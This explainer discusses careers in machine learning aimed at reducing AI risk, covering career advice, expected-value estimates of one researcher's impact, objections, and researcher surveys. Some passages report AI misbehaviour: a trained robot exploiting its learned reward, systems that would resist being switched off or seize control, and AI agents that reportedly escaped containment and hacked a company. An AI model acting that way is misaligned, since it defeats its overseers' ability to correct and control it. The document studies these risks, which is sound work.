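# Entering machine learning to reduce AI risk: the motive, the career-choice arguments and the ethics of capability research

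## What is the choice, and how did it come about?

Some people train in machine learning because they believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that their own work could make one slightly less likely. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which engineers give a program examples or feedback and let an algorithm adjust it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its rules themselves. Today's leading AI systems are built this way, so people who enter the field to make AI safer learn the same methods as the people whose work worries them, and often apply to the same employers. AI researchers have debated this choice since the 2010s, as have effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited time and money.

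A computer science graduate who fears advanced AI could stay out of the field, research ways to make AI systems safer at a university, non-profit or company, or join a team that builds stronger models. She might join such a team to learn the trade, gain some say over how the company behaves, or move to safety work later, but she may also speed up the development she fears. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study by Ahmed and colleagues of the community around these fears, opens with an invented student who makes this last choice. She reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, resolves to work on risks from AI, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads papers on making such models safer. Ahmed and colleagues write that real people follow a very similar path.

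Others with the same fear have chosen differently. Alice Blair dropped out of MIT because she was afraid she might not live to graduate, she told Landymore in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work.) She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to dev.ua. Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, quit the company and the industry in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, stayed. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reported that he publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

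### The terms of the argument

Capability research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Because the first definition depends on a project's effect and the second on its aim, a single project can be both, and much of the later dispute is about such projects.

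People in the field disagree about where safety research ends. The simplest definition includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that definition appealing but argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and their organisations talk. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, told Wiblin and Harris (2018) that AI safety was "definitely not one field" in *PhD or programming?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Proving theorems about ideal decisions and testing whether tiny changes to a picture break an image classifier are both called AI safety, but they have little else in common.

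Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists it as one of four problems, alongside making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, and reducing the dangers of deployment. An experiment with a simulated robot shows on a small scale why alignment is hard. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted the robot to do a backflip, but found it tricky to write a formula that rewards one. They instead showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict those judgements and turned its predictions into a score, which the robot was trained to increase. A few hundred comparisons were enough to teach it the backflip.

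The training could also go wrong, as Jan Leike, one of the researchers, explained to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. When people stopped giving feedback but the robot kept learning, it drifted into movements that the scoring network had not been trained on. The network still scored them with full confidence, and the robot sometimes learned strange behaviour that scored well but that nobody wanted.

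Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm to a large part of humanity. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control. A frontier AI company develops the most capable models of its time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do now. The career arguments also use two ideas from economics. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of ten lives. Marginal effect is what one more worker adds to what others are already doing. The graduate has to ask about both the importance of the field and their own marginal effect, because one more recruit may change very little even in a very important field.

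### Why some researchers fear a catastrophe and others do not

The fear is that the backflip problem will recur in a much more powerful system. In the scenario Leike called classical, somebody gives a very capable system an objective that is easy to write down but is not what they care about, and the system pursues it relentlessly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* adds that such a system might form and carry out plans that take away humanity's ability to influence the world, and that governments or others could misuse even a system without that fault. Many researchers give this some weight. In a survey of thousands of them by Grace and colleagues, summarised in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10%, depending on the wording. The mean was between 15 and 20%, because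 a worried minority pulled it up. Some doubters think that no such system is near; Landymore, reporting Blair's decision, noted that experts saw nothing of the kind close at hand. Others, whom Ahmed and colleagues group under the name "AI ethics", want attention on the well-documented harms that AI already does. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a further criticism from a recent paper, that a small, tight-knit set of authors, sincerely worried, writes most of the papers on "rogue" AI behaviour and may read too much into the results. Doubt that such systems are near has since become less common. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, names the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among people who until recently expected a long wait, though she was herself arguing for urgency. The criticism about bias does not depend on how fast AI improves.

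### From philosophy to machine learning

The worry is older than modern machine learning. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines would come closer to dominance as they grew more efficient. The sustained argument began around 2000 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Transformer reports that many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the best-known illustration of the worry, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.

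Neither man was a machine learning researcher, and the argument did not depend on machine learning, since it applied to any sufficiently capable agent with a badly chosen goal. MIRI's later research was mathematical, and even in 2018 Leike thought a PhD in logic was probably the right preparation for its main agenda. University researchers mostly avoided the subject; David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed it as "very fringe". A student who shared the fear in 2008 would have had little reason to think a machine learning course was the way to address it, and would have struggled to find a supervisor who took it seriously.

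Between 2014 and 2016 the argument about AI risk spread into the machine learning field. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set it out at book length. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter in which AI researchers and public figures called for work on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter made it somewhat safer for people in the field to raise the matter. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper described faults that an experimenter could study in ordinary learning systems rather than in an all-powerful agent, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or a program that finds a loophole in its scoring rule. That year the computer scientist Stuart Russell also founded a centre for such research at Berkeley, and 80,000 Hours began to rank risks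 from AI as the world's most pressing problem.

The technology had also changed. Olsson said in 2018 that many people would have preferred hand-built systems whose every part they understood, but that progress was coming from systems that learn from masses of data, without anyone deciding exactly what they learn. Anyone who wanted to make powerful AI safe would probably have to make learned systems safe. She also cautioned people who had come to the subject through *Superintelligence* that its examples were "quite far removed from the actual work".

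### 2018: a PhD, or six weeks

In an interview published in March 2018, Leike, then on DeepMind's technical safety team, recommended a machine learning PhD to anyone in a position to do one, because too few people had that training. His team wanted to hire more people with both the training and an interest in safety than it could find. He thought the talent gap was so much larger than the funding gap that he would not worry about adding money. This counted against "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. He had himself moved from theory to experiments, having concluded that experimental work was under-explored and easier to make progress on.

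He valued the PhD for the research skills it taught. He said that people who became independent safety researchers early tended not to do well. He advised prospective applicants to study mathematics and computer science, prefer the harder courses, publish a paper before applying, and choose a supervisor with time for them over a famous one. He added that they did not need to be mathematical geniuses.

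Leike thought people worried too much about doing capability research while they trained, which is the graduate's main concern. He said that safety problems and other machine learning problems called for the same tools. He advised people to build career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that would let them do more later, and to switch to safety once they were competent. Leike had posts to fill when he gave this advice. It is good evidence that safety teams were short of people in 2018, but much weaker evidence that the capability work done along the way was harmless, and he gave no argument for that beyond the shared tools.

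Eight months later Olsson described a shorter route in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide she wrote with the organisation's staff. She argued that some safety questions required coding experiments and working prototypes, so teams needed engineers as well as scientists, and engineers did not need a doctorate. The case study was Daniel Ziegler, who had left a machine learning PhD at Stanford. He asked Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and spent about six full-time weeks learning it with a housemate. They read 20 to 30 papers on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), spending roughly two hours on each.

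More usefully, they rebuilt a few of the main algorithms from scratch, spending two to ten days on each. They tested each one on an easy task before trying harder ones such as Atari games, and looked for bugs when the scores were low. Ziegler then interviewed and got the job, whereas his PhD might have taken six years.

Ziegler's success alone does not show how many others could do the same, and he already had a computer science degree from MIT and was a strong programmer. Olsson asked for a technical degree or comparable experience, the ability to pass a Google software engineering interview, usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and, for people new to building machine learning systems, at least 200 hours of focused practice. Her readers did not need to work on safety while they learned, and anyone unable to get a safety job straight away could take another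 job for the experience and transfer later. Both Leike's route and Olsson's therefore led through ordinary machine learning and could include some capability work. The guide's list of further reading now includes a warning that a job at a leading AI company might cause harm.

### 2025: a careers organisation makes its bet

The shortage seems to have shifted towards managers since Leike described it. According to a February 2022 update to Olsson's guide, engineers were needed more than ever, and 80,000 Hours estimated that year that only about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risk from AI. By then some safety-minded researchers, including Amodei, had founded their own AI company, Anthropic. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, later rose about twentyfold in three years. 80,000 Hours now attributes the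 difficulty of getting a job to a lack of managers. The same page lists a "real risk of doing harm" among the career's drawbacks, which is considerably more cautious than Leike thought necessary.

80,000 Hours went further in March 2025 and made AI its main focus, as Bowerman (2025) announced on the Effective Altruism Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AI was already its top-ranked problem, but staff now thought it plausible that frontier AI companies would build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have guessed five years before. They also believed that people could still influence the outcome while laws and norms remained unsettled, and that few were trying. The organisation therefore almost stopped writing new articles on unrelated subjects, but it kept the old ones online and still listed some other jobs. It did not tell everyone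 to work on AI, and it warned that employees of AI companies in particular could do a great deal of accidental harm.

One reader replied that a broad careers service that had built up trust over thirteen years would be hard to replace, and that a world close to AGI would still need specialists in nuclear and biological risks who had never accepted the forecast. She wanted the AI work to go ahead under a separate name. Staff answered that they had to decide what to do with the people and website they already had, and that the website did not convey how urgent they thought the problem was. 80,000 Hours conceded in the announcement that it was "taking a bet". If AGI is decades off, other causes will have lost a good deal of help because of the narrower focus, and even people who think AI is dangerous can object on those grounds.

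The advice became even more urgent in 2026. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast, used to answer "maybe" when friends asked whether to switch to AI safety, because many of them were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. She now tells listeners who expect superintelligence soon to make the switch. She argues that companies are close to handing AI development over to their own models, after which she thinks a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months. She allows that there may be more time, but if there isn't, a student who starts the PhD that Leike recommended will still be in the early years of it when that point comes.

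## How is one person's entry into machine learning supposed to lower the risk of catastrophe?

Rodriguez's advice to switch now, like Leike's slower advice before it, assumes that one more person can make a worthwhile difference to the danger from AI. The argument is that advanced AI has some real chance of causing a catastrophe, and that research can lower that chance. Few people do this research, and because researchers tend to take the most promising problems first, someone who joins while the field is small adds more than someone who joins when it is crowded. Even a tiny cut in a risk to eight billion people saves many lives on average, so the argument doesn't require the newcomer to be a genius or catastrophe to be likely. But nearly every step depends on the size of some effect or probability, and someone can accept every step and still estimate that one newcomer's expected benefit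 is close to zero.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Effective altruists usually break the claim into scale, neglectedness and tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the three so that they multiply. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the effort going into it. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already has, because one more person is a larger proportional increase in a small field than in a big one. As fractions, the three look like this:

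(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra person, which is what the graduate wants to know.

The multiplication holds for any numbers, so it proves nothing about AI by itself. It is useful because people can partly estimate scale and neglectedness separately, which leaves tractability as the hard part to estimate. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only 1% where it is slow. 80,000 Hours rates technical safety research as "moderately tractable" and adds that this is highly uncertain.

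80,000 Hours turns the fractions into scores, with two points for every factor of ten. Removing a 10% risk of extinction scores 16 for scale. A field of 1,000 full-time workers scores 6 for neglectedness, and a problem that would shrink by a tenth if the field doubled scores 6 for solvability. The total is 28, which 80,000 Hours equates with a cut in existential risk of 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, for each extra person. This matches a direct calculation: doubling the field would remove a tenth of the 10% risk, or one percentage point, which is then divided among the thousand newcomers. 80,000 Hours calls these conversions extremely approximate and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

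Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to measure, but a head count can miss relevant work. The 2022 estimate was about 300 technical workers. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), an essay by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, cites a September 2025 count of about 600, plus some 500 people in non-technical jobs. Neither total is meant to include engineers who make commercial models more reliable for business reasons. 80,000 Hours accounts for such indirect work by lowering the solvability score, since others will already have tried many of the good ideas, but how far to lower it is a matter of judgement.

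It can also be a bad sign that few people work on a problem. Few institutes study the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. If people stayed away from a field because it was hopeless, the lack of people would be no reason to join. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to how few people work on a problem, and the ageing example shows how that could happen.

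### Does it help to arrive early?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a mathematical reason to expect each newcomer to add less than the last. He considers a problem that will be solved after a fixed amount of work, somewhere between x and y years, when nobody knows the amount even to the nearest factor of ten. He spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so that 100 to 1,000 years is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of success after z years of work is then ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). Every doubling of the total work adds the same amount to that chance, and one further year adds about 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)), which shrinks as z grows. If the problem could take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 years of work, that range covers about ten doublings, each adding about 10 percentage points. Going from 100 to 200 years of work therefore raises the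 chance of success as much as going from 50,000 to 100,000.

The history of research fits this pattern fairly well. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while resources for science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. MIT Sloan summarised a study in which semiconductor research effort had risen 18-fold since the early 1970s to keep chips improving at the same rate.

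Those fields are mature, though. For young fields, Cotton-Barratt cites a study suggesting that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the square root of the total, so returns diminish more slowly. The formula is also a way to estimate returns when little is known about the problem, and it can fail when people know more, for instance that any solution needs a lot of routine work before it can succeed. A reader of Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) gave the example of Chris Olah, who may have no chance of making AI safe alone, however brilliant he is, whereas a whole organisation might. In that case, later arrivals would matter more than the first.

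Arriving early also counts for less if the field is going to grow anyway. Suppose that 300 people work on AI safety today and that 3,000 will by the time anyone builds a dangerous system. Without one of the 300, the field would have 2,999 people at that point. If only the final head count matters, the early entrant contributes no more than the last person to join. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, which introduced an early calculator based on Cotton-Barratt's method, therefore asks users how large the field will be when the risky systems arrive. One reader objected that early work is worth more per person because some research can't be sped up by adding people later. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from diminishing returns.

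An early entrant can also bring in people who would not otherwise have joined the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, argues that persuading one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles a person's lifetime effect. But the friend could also claim credit for that career, and adding the two claims together would count it twice.

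### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how to estimate one person's effect. Suppose each doubling of the number of safety workers, N, cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. The total cut is then 0.01 × log₂ N. One more worker adds the slope of that curve, which is 0.01 ÷ (N × ln 2), or about 0.0144 ÷ N. With 1,000 workers, the newcomer lowers the risk by about 1.4 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that is about 115,000 expected lives saved.

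An expected 115,000 lives is not a forecast that the newcomer will save a small city. In this example they have roughly one chance in 70,000 of making the difference between catastrophe and survival, and otherwise they save nobody. Changing one assumption at a time moves the result as follows:

| Assumption | Cut in risk from one more worker | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 workers, 1 point per doubling | 1.4 in 100,000 | 115,000 |
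| 300 workers | 4.8 in 100,000 | 385,000 |
| 10,000 workers | 1.4 in a million | 11,500 |
| 0.1 point per doubling | 1.4 in a million | 11,500 |
| 45% chance of doing equal harm instead | 1.4 in a million | 11,500 |
| 50% chance of doing equal harm instead | none | 0 |

The exact shape of the curve has little effect on the estimate of one person's contribution. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 workers cuts the risk by one percentage point, the first of the extra thousand cuts it by 1.4 in 100,000 on a logarithmic curve, 1.2 on a square-root curve and 1.0 on a straight line. The estimate is directly proportional to the guess about how much a doubling achieves, so that guess matters more than the curve's shape.

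The chance of doing harm can turn the expected benefit into a loss, while a larger field or a less tractable problem can only shrink it. For a worker with a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, the expected benefit is only a tenth of the original figure. If the chance of harm is instead 55%, the expected benefit is negative, and by this calculation they should not enter the field.

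Enrolling on a machine learning course also does not in itself increase N, which is the number of people doing useful safety research. If a student has a one-in-ten chance of ending up in such work, the 115,000 falls to 11,500, before accounting for any harm the student might do on the way or the chance that somebody else would have done the same work.

### What people get when they do the sum

Several people have published estimates of this kind, mostly on effective altruist and related forums. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures the benefit in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or about 8,000 expected lives among people now alive. It starts with 350 workers and assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. If the benefit grows logarithmically with the number of workers, one more career averts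 49 microdooms. The estimate falls to 10 if the benefit grows linearly and an increase from 350 workers to 10,000 cuts the risk by 10 points.

The figure of 49 rests on nearly the same assumption as the worked example, since a 20-point reduction spread over the doublings between one worker and 100,000 is about 1.2 points per doubling. This also implies that the first 350 workers have already cut the risk by about 10 points, which is a lot to credit to such a small field. With 1,100 workers instead of 350, the figure falls to about 16.

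A third version in the same essay assumes that a tenth of the workers produce nine-tenths of the benefit. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms and the mean worker 286. Taylor argues that people who don't yet know how good they will be should use the mean, because they might turn out to be among the few who matter most. That argument is sound, but the 286 figure is 10 percentage points divided among 350 people, so it describes the average worker already in the field, and the next one adds less. On a logarithmic curve, the average effect exceeds the marginal effect by a factor of about ln N. For a field of 350 that is nearly six, which is the ratio of 286 to the marginal figure of 49. A commenter pointed out that Taylor's own estimate also used the average in place of the marginal effect, and Taylor added a correction.

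*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) also divides the whole field's benefit by the number of researchers. In its low estimate, 10,000 researchers working for 20 years have a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1%, so each saves about one life per year of work, slightly fewer than the essay's estimate for giving £3,000 a year to charity. In its middle estimate, 2,500 researchers working for five years have a 50% chance of cutting the risk by 5%, so each saves one life for every five minutes of work. The middle estimate is about 25,000 times the low one, and nearly all of the difference comes from guesses.

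*What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the Pennsylvania student's deliberately sceptical estimate, assumes a 0.75% chance of catastrophe and that each doubling of all the research ever done cuts the remaining risk by 5%. It discounts the work of new graduates, who tend to produce less, and then counts only 30% of what remains, because someone else might have filled the post. By this estimate, a safety career does as much good as giving about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives cheaply.

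The student admits to making up the 5%, because nobody has measured it. In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety, the forecasting group credited with the 0.75%, pointed out that the group's real estimate had been 25%. The student had drafted the essay with an AI model's help, could not say where the wrong figure came from, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The mistake made the risk about thirty times too low, so correcting it strengthens the conclusion. But the student didn't notice an error that large, which leaves little reason to trust the calculation's result.

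Another calculator, *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, compares the date AGI arrives with the date researchers solve alignment. Users enter when they expect each, how they think AGI would go by default, and how much they and their organisation would help. The companion post, *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, says that the tool treats progress on AGI and progress on safety as independent and calls this "vastly inaccurate". This simplification is awkward for somebody entering machine learning, because their work may affect both dates.

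The Center for AI Safety's models of training programmes avoid some of these guesses by estimating only how much research a programme produces. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts years of research, adjusted for the researcher's ability, the relevance of the topic and the date of the work. In its simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working on a relevant topic for 58 years. That gives an expected 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total.

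After all adjustments, a university student group produces about 140 adjusted research years per million dollars, a summer course 19, and paying a talented scientist directly 170. These figures depend heavily on a 20% discount for each year the research is delayed. The Center applies this discount because it thinks early work helps a young subfield grow, but others think the most useful research will need more advanced models to study, in which case waiting could make it more valuable. The Center's staff describe most of their inputs as "first-pass guesses". They also don't estimate how much the research reduces risk, a step that the people behind the other estimates have to invent.

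Most of these estimates make a safety career look very valuable, but several share the logarithmic curve, so they are not independent evidence. None has a measured value for a doubling, and some come from people who were choosing the career themselves.

### Objections to the risk and to the priority

The quickest way to reject the argument is to deny the risk. *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* lists what 80,000 Hours considers the best reasons for doing so. AI systems may turn out to be easy to steer. Slow progress would let researchers fix faults as they appear, and developers have strong incentives to build systems that behave. Several powerful systems might keep one another in check, and many past alarms about new technology were exaggerated. 80,000 Hours answers that people don't need to be certain of the risk, because a meaningful chance of existential catastrophe is worth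 a lot of effort to reduce. It also points to an incident in which AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company. This is evidence against the idea that such systems are easy to steer, but much weaker evidence that they could cause extinction.

The "meaningful chance" still needs a number. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% in a forecasting tournament, according to a 2023 report that the Pennsylvania student cites. A 0.38% risk cannot fall by a whole percentage point, so the worked example does not fit their estimate. If a doubling removed a twentieth of that risk, the 115,000 expected lives would fall to about 2,200, which is still a great deal for one career.

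Sceptics therefore weaken the argument more when they question whether the research helps. If companies will fix dangerous faults anyway to sell their products, the risk is lower, and an extra safety worker also does less to reduce the risk that remains.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but want the effort to go to harms it already causes. Somebody who works on biased or intrusive systems can identify the victims and find out whether a remedy worked, while somebody who works to prevent extinction may never learn whether they helped. 80,000 Hours replies that extinction risk from AI is larger in scale and more neglected, and uses AI's environmental harm as a comparison. Data centres could use 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, but 80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change causes extinction below one in a million, and hundreds of billions of dollars a year already go towards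 fighting climate change.

The reply works for climate change because so many people are already fighting it. Other present harms may have far fewer people working on them, and those people would have to be counted before calling any of these harms less neglected than alignment. Being able to see results also matters for tractability, the weakest part of the case for safety research. 80,000 Hours itself lists doubts about the arguments and a better fit with another problem among the reasons not to work on AI.

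### Small chances and large stakes

Another objection is that the argument would have people base their lives on a tiny probability. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires giving up a sure good for any chance, however small, of a large enough one. Maximising expected value is fanatical in this sense when the rewards have no upper limit.

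The comparison is fairest for versions of the argument that count future generations, because the possible number of future people has no obvious limit. 80,000 Hours counts them when it ranks problems, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The worked example used only the 8 billion people now alive. The Pennsylvania student's calculation counted about 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born. Counting only those alive today would cut the $5.1 million a year to about $450,000, which is still more than all but a few people could give away.

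If only people alive today count, the date of the catastrophe matters. The low estimate of one life per year of work is based on the assumptions that extinction comes in 30 years and that people alive today have 40 years left on average, so they would lose a quarter of their remaining life. By that measure, the worked example's 115,000 lives would be equivalent to about 29,000 full ones.

The probabilities are also less extreme than the mugger's. *How much does work in AI safety help the world* offers a rough test. Fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence humanity has over its future, so a person whose chance of averting catastrophe is much lower than 1 in 10 billion can probably find a better use for their share. The worked example's 1.4 in 100,000 is more than 100,000 times that threshold. If a thousand potential researchers all ignored a chance that small, nobody would do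 the work, and in the example a reduction in risk of a percentage point would be lost. Hardly anyone thinks a reduction of that size is too small to matter.

Taylor answers the mugging objection by saying that people should reason about expected values from evidence. This is the right distinction, because nothing supports the mugger's promise. But the published estimates have almost no evidence behind their figure for the benefit of a doubling. The worked example therefore avoids the charge of fanaticism only if the person using it has a reason to believe that safety research reduces the risk by roughly the amount they assumed.

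### Not knowing whether the effect is good

Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the worry that an action's long-run effects are so large and hard to foresee that nobody can say whether it does more good than harm. Taylor grants that this is true of nearly everything people do, but thinks extinction is a relatively clear case because there is little doubt that it would be bad. But a person can be sure that extinction is bad and still have no idea whether their own work makes it more or less likely.

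Another of Taylor's readers listed ways the work could backfire. A busy safety field may reassure decision-makers who ought to be alarmed. Fixing small faults may prevent the minor disasters that would have led governments to act. Researchers may publish dangerous ideas because publication helps their careers, and talk of powerful AI may draw people into building it. The reader also quoted Alexander Berger, who relayed Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the largest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not claim that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad.

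Some people try to include the possibility of harm in the calculation. One commenter on the Pennsylvania student's essay pointed to a model whose default settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of a good effect if it has any. If good and bad effects are the same size, the expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if every effect were good.

That works for someone who trusts the 70%. Suppose instead that the graduate can say only that her chance of doing equal harm is between 30% and 60%. In the worked example, her expected effect then ranges from 46,000 lives saved to 23,000 lost, and she can't calculate where in that range it falls. She could use the midpoint and go ahead, but that choice is arbitrary, and if she chose a slightly more pessimistic figure, she would stay out.

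Another commenter on the same essay suggested a test that does not depend on such a number. He wrote that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why safety work has done harm in the past and a plan for avoiding more of it. He believed that much past safety work had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Others in the field dispute that, but a graduate with no view on the question has no grounds for estimating her chance of doing harm at 30% rather than 60%.

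## Who takes up this motive, and what moved them?

Not everyone who takes up AI safety first calculates how much good it would do. Alex Irpan, who left a robotics team in 2024 to join the AI safety team at Google DeepMind, wrote on his blog that he was not "crunching the numbers of my expected utility". He was interested in how to make AI agents choose good actions, and he thought that was reason enough.

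The evidence about people like him consists of head counts, surveys of the wider machine learning profession, and personal accounts. The surveys mostly asked researchers in general what they thought of the danger, and did not ask people who had moved into safety work why they did. The personal accounts are therefore the main evidence about motives, and there are few of them.

### How many people do this work?

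80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022. About 300 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy. The organisation was 90% confident that the total was between 200 and 1,000. It thought that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, but was very unsure of that figure.

The September 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers was more detailed. Its compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. The technical list has 68 active organisations with 620 people in total. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any company. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. The best-fitting curve shows the technical workforce growing by 21%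 a year, which would double it about every three and a half years.

Readers soon found faults in the list. A researcher at Russell's centre in Berkeley pointed out that it covers organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it leaves out academics who do the same work under another name. It also omits many Chinese groups. His own centre had about 18 technical people, but the list gave it 10. The list also overcounts in places. It gives a Cambridge institute 25 people, although one of the institute's staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and it enters one research organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

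The doubling since 2022 may therefore partly reflect a more thorough search. 80,000 Hours has also estimated that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, a wider category. On the logarithmic curve, a newcomer to a field of 3,000 adds a tenth as much as a newcomer to a field of 300.

### What does the rest of the profession think?

Most machine learning researchers do not work on safety, but many approve of it. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed in autumn 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences. Of these, 524 (17%) answered at least part of it, and 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it then had. In a similar survey in 2016, the share was 47%.

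Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the change in wording may explain part of that rise. The 2016 survey described safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities, and gave research on long-term existential risks as an example. The 2019 survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Few AI developers would object to those goals, and much of that work also makes products easier to sell.

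The broad definition also affects who counts as a safety researcher. In 2019, 15% of respondents said they were "very familiar" with AI safety, which the questionnaire explained as having worked on the topic. If the same share held for everyone on the mailing list, about 450 of them had worked on AI safety by 2019. That is more than the 400 people 80,000 Hours estimated worldwide three years later, so the two figures must cover different kinds of work.

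Wanting a subject to have more priority also takes much less commitment than changing jobs for it. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing that commitment when they asked about military work. In their survey, 31% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Many researchers evidently think of their work in moral terms. But respondents risk nothing by threatening resignation on a questionnaire. The weapons question also concerned a specific project with an obvious purpose, whereas people disagree about whether ordinary AI research adds to the risk of catastrophe at all.

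### Do the arguments change people's minds?

In February and March 2022, Gates (2022), a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 researchers who had recently published machine learning papers, for 40 to 60 minutes each. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, because mentioning them might have attracted mainly people who already cared about them. In the interim results, about 76% had heard of AI safety but only 39% had heard of AI alignment, and some of those might not have been able to define it.

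Gates presented the case for concern in two steps. The first claim was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Many researchers agreed, partly because they had seen present-day systems do something similar. The second claim was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. Researchers were much less willing to accept this second claim. Some answered that nobody would design a system's rewards that way, or that people could physically stop the machine. Others had disagreed before this point, because they thought AGI would never arrive or that ordinary progress would solve the alignment problem.

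The gap between the two steps is easy to understand. An engineer can see the first kind of failure when a robot learns a strange movement because it scores well, but Gates granted that no system in 2022 showed the second kind. Researchers today could also consider the agents that escaped containment and hacked a company, so the 2022 answers are a poor guide to what they believe now. The answers are also an imperfect measure of opinion in 2022, because Gates often argued back during the interviews, and Russia invaded Ukraine while they were going on, which may have made catastrophe in general seem more likely.

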